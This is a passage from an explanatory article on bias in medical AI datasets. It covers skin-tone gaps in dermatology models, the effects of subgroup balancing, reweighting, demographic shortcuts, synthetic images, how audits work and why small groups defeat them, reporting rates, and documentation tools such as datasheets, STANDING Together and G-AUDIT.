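| Program | AUC on its original test | AUC in DDI, light skin | AUC in DDI, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Model trained on HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm detected about 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. All three programs also did far worse on light skin than in their original tests. One reason is that doctors biopsy the lesions they are unsure about, so the DDI images are harder than most. Another is that the dataset includes diseases that were rare or absent in the programs' training data. When the team removed the uncommon diseases, the gap in AUC disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark), which was trained on images from both Asian and white patients. The gap remained for the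 other two programs, whose training images came mostly from white patients.

The team later enlarged the dataset to 656 images and used some of them for *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. This closed the gap between light and dark skin, although *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a recent review, says only that it reduced the gap. This is the most direct evidence that adding under-represented patients helps. But the new images also added uncommon diseases and biopsy-confirmed labels, and the team tested the improved models on images from the same collection. The result therefore shows that a small, carefully made dataset can improve a model for patients like those in it, but not how much of the improvement came from adding dark skin.

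### Skin tone or unfamiliar disease?

The gap persists in more recent work. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, reports a high pooled AUC of about 0.88. But accuracy tended to be higher for skin types I to III than for types IV to VI, and it fell considerably in community clinics and on smartphone photographs.

Models that can discuss an image in words still perform poorly on some skin tones. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) scores models by their performance on the skin tone they handle worst. On the DDI images, the older model LLaVA-Med scored 1.4%. SkinGPT-R1, which its developers designed with fairness in mind, scored 7.1%, which is about five times as high but still too low for clinical use.

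Adding dark-skinned patients may be less urgent than adding a wider range of diseases. Public collections consist mostly of moles and skin cancers on light skin, while a clinic in a poorer country sees mostly rashes and infections, often on dark skin. A model may fail there because of the skin tone, the disease or both. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate these causes. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy in each category. A model trained on skin cancers scored 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on SCIN, a collection dominated by conditions other than growths. On DDI, a collection where the diagnoses are broadly similar across skin tones, its scores for the best and worst skin tone groups differed by 0.14, and the worst group was the lightest.

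The contrast is smaller than it looks, because guessing would score 0.5 on DDI's two categories but only about 0.14 on SCIN's seven. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, the drop for unfamiliar conditions is 0.49 (from 0.57 to 0.08) and the skin tone gap is 0.28. Some of the drop may also be due to the camera, since SCIN consists of ordinary photographs and the cancer model had learned from images taken through a dermoscope, a magnifier with its own light. However, the true skin tone gap could be much smaller than 0.14, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and with so few, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 between the best and worst of three groups.

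Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they cite an earlier study of a private teledermatology service in which errors also depended more on the disease than on the patient's demographic group. The *Dermoscopy* review describes a similar failure in a 2019 competition, where the best program's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on a more realistic dataset. Diagnoses missing from its training data were especially hard. If disease is the larger cause, a few hundred images of the rashes a clinic in Kampala ordinarily sees would help it more than another thousand images of melanoma on dark skin. Kunwor and colleagues found that a model already trained on a wide range of skin conditions needed about ten labelled images per category to reach most of the attainable accuracy.

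Lesions may also be harder to read on dark skin, even in a balanced dataset. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (2026) notes that a lesion's features can blend into surrounding pigment, and that dermatologists report the same difficulty. If so, better lighting or cameras might help more than adding patients.

### Changing the mix in chest X-rays

In a classic 2020 experiment on balance, Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues in Argentina trained models on chest X-rays from two public collections. They varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points and kept the total number of images the same. The models did worse on whichever sex was under-represented. Even with a 25:75 mix, they did worse on the minority sex, on average, than with an even mix. Many researchers took this as proof that balanced data make fair models.

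In some later experiments, however, accuracy on images of women stayed the same or fell as their share of the training data rose. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, using chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, skin lesions from HAM10000, online comments, and handwritten digits coloured red or green. For each dataset, they trained a starting model on a random sample. They then split the data into two groups in many different ways. For each split, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

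For each split, the team fitted a straight line to the results. The slope estimates how much a group's balanced accuracy rises when the group's share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives some of the slopes from the experiments in which the team fine-tuned the whole model.

| Dataset and task | Groups compared | Gain in balanced accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lung | Front and side views | 3.4 |
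| | Portable and fixed scanners | 2.6 |
| | Under and over 60 | 0.9 |
| | Women and men | 0.4 |
| | White and non-white | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions, malignant or benign | Archive the image came from | 12.9 |
| | Women and men | 5.8 |
| | Under and over 50 | 4.9 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 |
| | Race mentioned or not | 3.7 |

Sex made almost no difference in chest X-rays but a noticeable one in skin lesions, so no general rule about balancing the sexes can be right. Neither of the usual explanations, a group's rarity in the starting model's data or that model's poor performance on the group, consistently predicted which groups gained most.

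Alloula and colleagues propose that whether adding patients helps depends on how a model represents each group. A model turns every image into a list of numbers, then draws a boundary between the lists that indicate disease and those that don't. If X-rays of men and women with fluid around the lung produce similar lists, a boundary learned from men will also work for women. Front and side views produce different lists, so the model needs examples of both. The team measured how far apart the groups were with the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Across the real datasets, groups that were further apart gained more from a larger share of the training data.

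They also proved a limited version of the claim. Suppose that, among people with the same diagnosis, the distance between two groups is at most ε, and that developers retrain only the final step of the model on two different mixes. The accuracy for either group can then change by at most

2ε + the change in overall accuracy.

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, neither group's accuracy can change by more than five points. But measured distances can be much larger: for low and high digits the distance was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points. The correlations in the experiments are better evidence, because the theorem often guarantees little.

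These results don't show that women can safely be left out of chest X-ray datasets, because the starting model had already learned from about 33,000 X-rays of both sexes. Even the version fine-tuned only on men had therefore trained on many X-rays of women. Larrazabal's men-only models had not, which may explain part of the disagreement. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, some effects were much larger. "Non-white" is a very broad group, so its lack of change could hide a difference for, say, Asian patients. Because the datasets stayed the same size, each added woman replaced a man. The study therefore tested the balance between groups, and a larger dataset with more patients from every group could still help everyone.

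A model with a slope of zero can still be more accurate for one group than the other, but changing the mix of patients will not alter that gap.

The team advises measuring the separation first and collecting data where it is large. In two large X-ray models trained by other developers, balancing by sex or race did little, while balancing by scanner type or view raised average subgroup accuracy by about three percentage points. Balancing by scanner type or view could still benefit any demographic group that has more than its share of portable X-rays.

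### Rebalancing without new patients

Developers often have no way to get more patients, so they adjust how much the existing ones count. Training works by reducing the model's average *loss*, a number that is higher the more wrong its predictions are. Take a dataset with 900 images of light skin and 100 of dark skin, and suppose the average loss is 0.2 on light skin and 0.6 on dark. The overall average is

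0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A change to the model that lowered the loss on dark skin to 0.5 but raised it on light skin to 0.22 would raise the overall average to 0.248, so ordinary training would reject the change.

*Inverse weighting* divides each image's loss by its group's share of the dataset. Each light-skin image is weighted 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and each dark-skin image 1/0.1 = 10, so each group has a total weight of 1,000. The change lowers the weighted average loss from 0.40 to 0.36, so training now keeps the change.

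*Resampling* has much the same effect by showing the model each dark-skin image nine times as often as each light-skin one, or by discarding 800 of the light-skin images. Both methods rely heavily on the same 100 images. By a standard formula, the weighted dataset of 1,000 images is only as informative about the overall average as 360 equally weighted ones. The model may also memorise the images it is trained on most often.

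*Training for the worst-off group* weights each group by its error rather than its size. The program calculates each group's average loss, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, updates the model and repeats. In the example, it would keep increasing the weight on dark skin until the two groups' losses were equal or the loss on dark skin stopped falling. If a group's loss is high because its labels are wrong, this method can make the model worse by training it to reproduce those errors.

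Daneshjou and colleagues trained a model on DeepDerm's data using a method meant to improve performance on the group where the model did worst. On DDI, the AUC was 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, almost the same as before. They concluded that the method could not make up for the lack of diverse images. But the method may have failed partly because the training data had no skin tone labels. The team instead grouped the images by diagnosis and source archive, assuming that skin tone varied between archives.

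When patients' groups are known, training methods can narrow the gaps between them without data from new patients. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to be equally certain about patients in different groups. On 10,015 skin images from HAM10000, the gap in sensitivity between groups fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the overall AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. On eye images for glaucoma, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31. HAM10000 records age and sex but not skin tone, so the skin result doesn't show whether the method helps patients with dark skin. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) found that reweighting worked better than an explicit penalty for unfairness when the groups were very unequal in size.

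### Shortcuts

Rebalancing can also leave untouched a different problem, in which the model infers who the patient is and uses that in place of signs of disease. Researchers call this a *shortcut*. In the MIMIC-CXR images that Alloula and colleagues used, 16% of those from people under 60 showed fluid around the lung, compared with 28% of those from older people. Suppose an X-ray has faint signs that are three times as likely in a patient with fluid as in one without. If the model can tell from the image that the patient is under 60, it can work out that

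odds = (0.16 / 0.84) × 3 ≈ 0.57, or a probability of 36%.

For an older patient with the same faint signs, the probability is 54%. If the hospital acts on probabilities above 50%, only the older patient gets a second look.

Doctors reason in a similar way, and at this hospital the scores would be right on average. But correcting the gap can cause false alerts if the developer then sells the program to a hospital where the disease is less common. Suppose she lowers the cut-off for patients under 60 to 35%, so that the younger patient is also flagged. At a new hospital where only 5% of younger patients have fluid, the same faint signs would mean a probability of about 14%. The program would still report 36%, because its scores reflect the first hospital's rate of disease, and six out of seven of these alerts would be false.

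The developer could instead rebalance the training data so that fluid is equally common in both age groups, which would make age useless as a clue. But the model might then rely on the look of a portable X-ray, which is an even stronger clue because fluid appeared in 35% of portable X-rays and 11% of those from fixed scanners. It is also less dependable, because hospitals differ in when they use portable machines.

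In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) show how many demographic clues a diagnostic model might pick up from microscope slides of tissue. Using 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of a New York health system, they trained models to predict each patient's sex, age group and self-reported race instead of disease. They compared ordinary training with training that balanced the demographic groups. They also tried training on balanced sets of cases with similar diagnoses, with a control that grouped cases in the same way but ignored diagnosis. The table gives the average AUC across organs.

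| Training | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Balanced | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Balanced sets, any diagnosis | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
| Balanced sets, similar diagnoses | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.594 |

Balancing the groups barely reduced the models' ability to tell them apart. The large drop in the third row comes from training on sets of cases, not from matching diagnoses, because the control shows nearly all of it. Matching diagnoses removed only another 0.005 to 0.017. (The age figures in the last two rows cover slightly different cases from those above them.)

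The AUCs behind these averages varied widely between organs. Among patients with similar diagnoses, the AUC was still 0.865 for identifying sex from stomach tissue and 0.728 for identifying race from skin, where pigment is a likely clue. The models identified Black patients more accurately than White patients, even though White patients supplied more training cases.

The study shows that diagnostic models could use this information even after the training data are balanced, but not that they do. Chen and colleagues also point out that each laboratory's staining and scanning leave distinctive traces on its slides, and that models can still recognise a slide's source after standard colour correction. If one laboratory's patients are mostly from one group, a model can learn features of the laboratory instead of the group, which will mislead it on slides from other laboratories.

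### Synthetic patients

Small groups get even smaller when researchers combine age, sex and race, and models can fail badly on particular combinations. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that a chest X-ray model's rate of missed disease in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Missed disease was also more common in some combined groups, such as Black women. The rarest combinations in one MIMIC-CXR training set had 47 to 92 images each, from as few as 26 patients. Some developers want to fill these gaps with artificial images.

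In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) built a generator that learns the effects of age, sex and race separately and then combines them. It can therefore generate an X-ray of an Asian man over 80 even if its training data include none, provided they include other Asian patients, other men and other people over 80. To test this, the team removed 16 combinations of age, sex and race from the training data. For all 16, CompDiff's images were on average closer to real X-rays of the missing group than those from two other generators, RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion.

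Two radiologists, who did not know where each image came from, rated the realism of CompDiff's images at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for real X-rays. FairDiffusion's images scored nearly as well as CompDiff's, at 4.13. For training, it matters more that an image shows the disease it is supposed to show. On this measure, which runs from −2 to +2, CompDiff's images scored 0.47 and real images 0.75.

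The team then trained diagnostic models on synthetic images, fine-tuned them on real ones and tested them on real patients from two datasets. Compared with RoentGen-v2's images, CompDiff's raised the median AUC for all ten sex, race and age groups on both datasets. The group that had done worst with RoentGen-v2's images improved in 84% of comparisons by sex, 88% by race and 72% by age. For models trained only on synthetic images, the average gain was about 0.01. These results show that CompDiff makes better training images than RoentGen-v2, but not that adding its images is better than using real ones alone.

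Adding generated images of under-represented patients may not improve a model, because the generator's information about a group comes only from its training data and its design. Suppose heart width varies between patients with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, and a dataset has 25 patients from a rare group. Their average will typically differ from the group's true average by about 10/√25 = 2 millimetres. A generator trained on them can produce 10,000 X-rays whose average is within a fraction of a millimetre of the average it learned, but that is still about 2 millimetres from the true one, so the extra images don't make the dataset more accurate about the group.

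Synthetic images can still be useful if the assumptions behind them are right. CompDiff assumes that what it learns about Asian patients and about older patients applies to older Asian patients. This lets it use information from patients the dataset does contain, but if age affects the lungs differently in one group, its images of that group will be inaccurate, and a model trained on them will learn the same errors. Synthetic skin images may be even riskier, since the *Algorithmic Bias* review cites evidence that image generators under-represent dark skin or produce images of it that are unreliable for diagnosis.

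Borrowing did seem to work in one experiment, which used synthetic patients to test a model rather than train it. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated one fixed model's accuracy for each combination of age, sex and race, then compared the estimates with results from a larger set of real patients. For the nine rarest combinations, estimates from CompDiff's synthetic images were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.074 for estimates from a small real test set. That test set had only 6 to 47 images for each combination, so the generator had probably learned from more real patients than the test set contained. For the nine most common combinations, the real test set gave much better estimates, which were off by 0.010 on average, compared with 0.038 for the synthetic images.

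## How datasets are audited for sociodemographic bias

Rebalancing a dataset or adding artificial patients can help when a group has too few patients, but neither can fix a wrong label or a faulty instrument. A developer therefore has to find out what is wrong with a dataset before choosing a remedy. A *dataset audit* is a systematic check of who is in a dataset, how its makers recorded and labelled them, and how well models perform on each group.

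### The steps of an audit

If a company wants to sell rural clinics in Lesotho a program it has trained to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, an auditor starts by writing down whom the program is for. "Adults with a cough who attend rural clinics in Lesotho" is specific enough to compare with a dataset, whereas "adults" would fit almost any collection of X-rays. The description should also include the clinics' equipment, because Alloula and colleagues found that the type of scanner can affect a model more than the patient's sex does.

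The auditor then compares the people in the dataset with the population it is described as representing. For a disease, she can use participation-to-prevalence ratios. In genetics, the GWAS Diversity Monitor tracks participant numbers by ancestry across the field. She should check place and income as well as age and sex, because a dataset from a private hospital in a capital city could have the right mix of ages and sexes but include nobody from a village.

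This comparison relies on the dataset's record of who belongs to each group, so she needs to know whether patients described themselves or a clerk guessed. Errors in these records can hide a gap. Suppose group A makes up 95% of a test set and group B 5%, and the program detects 90% of cases in A and 70% in B. If the records put 3% of A's members in B and a tenth of B's members in A, about 39% of the people listed under B really belong to A. The measured sensitivity for B is then

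0.61 × 70% + 0.39 × 90% ≈ 78%,

and the gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20.

Next, the auditor checks the labels and instruments against a better measurement in a random sample from each group. The samples must include people recorded as healthy. In the earlier example of two equally ill groups of 1,000, doctors missed 20 cases in A and 80 in B but never diagnosed a healthy person, so an auditor who rechecked only diagnosed patients would find no errors. If she examined 200 undiagnosed people from each group, she could expect to find about five missed cases in A and 18 in B, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

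The auditor then measures the model's performance on each group and reports a margin of error with every figure. Results from different audits are easier to combine if auditors agree on a measure. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* lists five studies of bias in medical imaging whose results cannot be combined. At least three of them used MIMIC-CXR, but one counted how often a model wrongly reported "no finding", another compared sensitivity between groups, and a third reported differences in the false negative rate by race.

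Finally, the auditor publishes the results and notes what she could not check. A statement that the test set included only 12 women with tuberculosis is easier for a clinic to act on than a general warning that the data may not represent all populations.

### Why small groups defeat audits

An auditor can follow all of these steps and still be unable to tell whether a program works for a small group. Suppose its sensitivity for group B is about 85%, and she wants to estimate it to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. By the usual approximation she needs

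1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

people from group B who have the disease. If the disease affects 10% of people, she needs 1,960 members of B to find 196 cases. If B makes up 5% of the sample, the whole sample must contain

196 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 39,200 people.

At the same rates, the official MIMIC-CXR test set of 293 patients would contain one or two people from B with the disease.

A sample of 39,200 is still too small for a reliable comparison between groups. If the program's true sensitivity were five points lower in B than in everyone else, the auditor would have a slightly less than 50% chance of detecting it. Testing many groups can also suggest differences that don't exist. Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups make 50 combinations, and at the usual 5% threshold, two or three of them would seem to differ from the rest by chance even if the program worked equally well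 for everyone.

Groups are as hard to compare when a disease is rare as when a group is small. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) similarly calculated how much data was needed to compare men and women in tests of programs that detect tuberculosis. Assuming a sensitivity of 90%, they needed at least 139 cases of each sex. One study in Lesotho and South Africa had 1,232 patients, about a tenth of whom had tuberculosis, and would have needed about 2,800. Another had 3,047 people, of whom 0.2% had the disease, and would have needed about 85,000 of each sex. By this standard, 14 of the 21 datasets they examined were probably too small to compare even the two largest groups, men and women.

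Without separate results for each group, an overall figure leaves a great deal of room for failure. If a program's overall sensitivity is S and a group has a share x of the cases, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is

1 − (1 − S) / x,

because at worst the group accounts for every missed case. Walston and colleagues applied this to Lunit Insight CXR, the product with the most studies in their review. Its sensitivity averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of patients on average. If they also had 47% of the cases, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group with 14% of the cases, which was the typical share of Asian patients where studies recorded race, it could be zero. Nothing suggests that the product is anywhere near that bad for anyone, but the overall figure cannot rule it out.

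An auditor who deliberately recruits only from B needs 1,960 people instead of 39,200. She could instead collect 196 known cases from hospital records, but diagnosed patients may have more obvious disease than patients whose disease doctors miss, which would make the program look better than it is. Walston and colleagues suggest that researchers whose own patients lack demographic records should also test a product on a benchmark with enough people in each group. This would reveal some gaps, although the patients in the benchmark may differ from those at the hospital that wants to use the product.

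### How often the necessary facts are missing

Many datasets and papers lack the information an audit needs. For *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026), a team led from IBM Research searched the abstracts of 4,719 papers in "omics", fields that measure large numbers of genes, proteins or other molecules at once. Only 2.7% mentioned ancestry or ethnicity. The share was 6.1% in genomics and 0.7% in transcriptomics, the study of gene activity. The overall share rose from 2.0% for papers published between 2015 and 2019 to 3.7% for those from 2023 and 2024. Sex or gender appeared in 3.0% of abstracts and socioeconomic status in 1.4%.

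These figures almost certainly understate how much researchers report. Abstracts are limited to a few hundred words, and authors usually describe their participants in the body of the paper. The team searched for set phrases, such as "European ancestry", so it would also have missed unusual wording. Some of the papers may have had no participants, since the index tag for human research also covers experiments on human cells. The low figures are stronger evidence that omics researchers seldom consider ancestry important enough to put in the abstract than that they fail to record it.

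Reporting in medical AI looks somewhat better but is still poor. Most reviewers in this field have looked beyond abstracts. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* covers nearly 400 studies of clinical AI, and *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers 268 on eye disease. A press release from the RSNA, a radiologists' society, cites a count of 23 public collections of chest X-rays.

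| What the researchers examined | Share giving race, ethnicity or ancestry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Omics abstracts, 2015–2024 | 2.7% | Rosen-Zvi and colleagues |
| Validation studies of commercial radiology AI | 8% | Walston and colleagues |
| Studies of clinical AI | 15% | *Gender and racial bias unveiled* |
| Public chest X-ray datasets | 17% | RSNA |
| Studies of AI for eye disease, 2020–2023 | 36% | *Multi-Year Analysis* |

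Some omissions are reasonable. In the review of clinical AI, 56% of American studies gave patients' ethnicity, compared with 15% worldwide. A Japanese team whose patients were nearly all Japanese, for example, may have seen no reason to report ethnicity. The failure of 31% of studies to give patients' sex or gender is harder to excuse.

Researchers also describe their patients much more often than they report how well the program worked for each group. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial products. Researchers broke down the patients by sex, age or race in 392 of the studies, but gave both the number of patients in a group and the program's performance on it in only 77 (14%). They gave both for race or ethnicity in only eight. One member of Walston's team designed the review and searched for studies, which may have affected the selection, but a somewhat different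 selection would hardly change such a low figure.

Manufacturer funding does not seem to be the explanation, because studies with it reported results by group about as often as others. Reporting also did not clearly improve over time. The odds that a study included such results rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the margin of error runs from a 4% annual fall to a 13% rise. The share of the eye studies that reported race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023.

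### Datasheets and the STANDING Together recommendations

Two of the main auditing tools are standard documents that describe a dataset or a trained model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets* in 2018, based on the sheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, the dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they created the data, who is in it, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. *Model cards* do the same for a trained model, including its intended uses and how well it performs.

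A datasheet can reveal a mismatch between a dataset and the people a model will serve before anyone trains the model. For example, a developer in Nairobi can see the problem without a statistical test if the datasheet lists one Boston hospital as the source of every patient. But a datasheet contains only what the dataset's makers know and choose to disclose. A company that used cost as a proxy label for illness could fill one in truthfully without mentioning that the health system spent less on Black patients. In *Introducing the Team Card*, Modise, Avanaki and colleagues (2025) credit datasheets with improving communication between the makers and users of datasets. Better communication may well lead to better models, but that alone doesn't show that models have improved.

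STANDING Together is a more detailed set of recommendations for health data, published by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues in December 2024 in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. More than 350 people from 58 countries took part in developing them. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a working group of patients, clinicians, computer scientists and regulators drafted the recommendations from a review of existing guidelines. The participants voted in four rounds, and the final text was settled at an in-person meeting.

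Lab Manager's *Increasing Transparency and Combating Bias in Medical AI* reports that the recommendations help dataset publishers identify the limits of their data, help developers judge whether a dataset suits their purpose, and cover how to test a product for bias. They therefore correspond closely to the steps of an audit, whereas a datasheet mostly describes the data. Xiao Liu, who led the project, compared data to a mirror and warned that wiping the mirror will not remove a stain from your shirt. Thorough documentation will make it easier to see when one group of patients gets worse care, but it will not improve that care.

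Agreement among 350 people is good evidence that the recommendations are sensible and acceptable to those who would have to follow them, but it doesn't show that they work. Walston and colleagues couldn't test this in their review because they searched for studies on 29 November 2024, less than three weeks before the recommendations came out.

Guidance alone does not seem to have been enough to increase reporting by group. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, a review of published recommendations, found that the number of relevant papers had grown exponentially since 2018, but Walston and colleagues found no clear rise in reporting by group over a period that includes those years. Journals, funders and regulators could make a difference by requiring what the guidance recommends.

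It is even harder to establish whether audits improve patients' health, because researchers rarely measure how medical AI affects health. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. These are too few trials to compare patients whose doctors used audited products with patients whose doctors used unaudited ones.

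### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Documentation lists facts about a dataset but does not show which ones a model could exploit as shortcuts. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) built G-AUDIT, a tool meant to find these shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, and the study appeared in a journal in July 2026.

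The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes the kind of problem the team had in mind, using the example of a dataset with some images from a cancer clinic and the rest from a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic's photographs often included a ruler, because doctors use rulers to track a tumour's growth. A model trained on these images could learn to associate rulers with cancer, then fail on smartphone photographs without rulers.

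G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as the clinic or the patient's age, two scores. *Utility* is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose half the images come from a cancer clinic, where 80% of the lesions are malignant, and half from a general clinic, where 20% are. Overall, half the lesions are malignant, so someone who knows nothing about an image faces an uncertainty of 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the clinic lowers this to

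−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits,

so the clinic's utility is about 0.28. An attribute that settled the label completely would score 1, and one unrelated to it would score 0.

*Detectability* is how well a model can predict the attribute from the data. To measure it, the researchers train a separate model to predict an attribute, such as the clinic, from the image and test it on new images. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. If clinic and cancer are correlated but the images from the two clinics look alike, a diagnostic model cannot use the clinic to predict cancer.

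Drenkow and colleagues tried the tool on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes of most concern described the images rather than the patients. Image height and width probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, so the model must have picked up other traces of the original format.

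To see how much an attribute with such a small utility score could harm a model's performance, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images that was about as strongly related to the diagnosis as the real attributes were. They trained diagnostic models on these images, then tested them on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was easier to detect than any real attribute and few hospitals would have data in which the relationship was so completely reversed.

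A second test used 5,201 extracts from medical records, and the task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because at this hospital system all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the children's clinic patients were Black.

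The tool can assess only attributes that someone recorded, so it would find the ruler only if the records noted which images contained one. In the skin test, the researchers also left out images with any missing attribute. If one clinic often failed to record skin colour, the audit would exclude most of its patients.

More importantly for sociodemographic bias, G-AUDIT does not detect under-representation. Suppose only 2% of a dataset's images show dark skin, and 20% of lesions are malignant on both light and dark skin. Skin colour then doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so its utility is zero. A model trained on so few images of dark skin could still perform badly on it, as DeepDerm did. The score of 0.000 for skin colour in the table therefore doesn't show that models trained on ISIC 2019 work equally well for everyone. A high score doesn't prove there is a fault either, because some attributes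 are real signs of disease, and an expert has to judge which ones are.

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a different measure, AEquity, based on a learning curve, which shows how a model's performance changes as it trains on more examples. If accuracy for group B is still rising when all the data have been used, adding more patients from B would probably help. If it has levelled off at a low value, the instruments, the labels or the model itself may be at fault. The curve can also mislead, because a model trained and tested on labels containing the same doctors' mistakes will seem to be learning well.

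There is reasonable evidence that G-AUDIT finds what it is designed to find. In records of 34,386 intensive care patients, the attributes it rated as detectable were mostly the ones that a model trained to predict death had picked up, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.92. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version, reports that the method reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts in a test involving hundreds of trained models. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* points out that the true bias in clinical data is unknown. Auditors therefore cannot count the natural faults a tool misses, but they can plant artificial ones and check whether it finds them.

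Drenkow and colleagues describe the tool's results as hypotheses for developers to follow up. They did not correct the datasets and then test whether new models treated patients more equally.

### Recording the team's own assumptions

The Team Card, which Modise and colleagues introduced in 2025, describes the people who build a medical AI system, whereas the tools above examine the data. In it, the team discusses how its members' backgrounds may have shaped its approach, then lists their roles, expertise, institutions, locations and identities. Members decide what to disclose about themselves, and the team updates the card as its membership changes.

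The card is the only one of these tools that directly addresses the view that homogeneous teams cause bias. It could show that nobody on a team has worked in the country where clinics will use its product, or that no patients were involved. Modise and colleagues also advise teams to record why they chose a proxy label and how closely it matches what they want to measure, which could help any team, whatever its make-up. Developers who had to write "we are using next year's cost in place of illness" might have asked whether the relationship between the two differs between groups.

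The main weakness of these cards follows from Harding's argument about shared assumptions. People can write down only the assumptions they notice, and a team is least likely to record those that all its members take for granted. An outsider reading the card might spot them, but only if the team has disclosed enough. Disclosure is voluntary, so a gap in a card may mean that the team lacks a perspective or that someone chose not to share something private.

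Modise and colleagues tried the card on themselves while writing their paper. The 16 authors came from many countries and professions, but on the card they acknowledged that most of them work for American institutions and that all are close to the medical establishment. They concluded that their social diversity had not automatically produced different ways of thinking, which they had to cultivate through deliberate discussion. The exercise involved no dataset or model, so it provides no evidence that the card reduces bias.

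The hope is that completed cards will eventually supply the data to test whether diverse teams build fairer systems. Researchers would have to compare each team's card with its system's performance gaps between subgroups. But teams that volunteer to fill in a card probably care more about bias than those that don't, and teams with more money may find it easier to recruit widely and collect better data. The comparison would be more convincing if a funder required a card from every team it supported and tested all their models on the same benchmark, with enough people from each group to detect a gap.

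## Changing recruitment, research teams and the rules

An audit can show that a dataset has too few people from a group, but it doesn't add more of them. Some remedies can be applied before anyone trains a model. Funders can recruit a wider range of participants or help a wider range of researchers take part, and lawmakers can require trial sponsors and developers to address such gaps.

### Recruiting a more varied cohort

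All of Us, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched nationally in 2018, aims to correct under-representation through recruitment. Its recruiters work through community organisations and local clinics as well as university hospitals, and people can also join online. Participants who give DNA can receive some of their own results. More than 888,000 people have enrolled, according to NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships*. In June 2026 the programme gave researchers data on 747,000 of them, including 535,000 whole genomes. NIH (2026) counts 86% of those 747,000 as members of communities historically under-represented in research.

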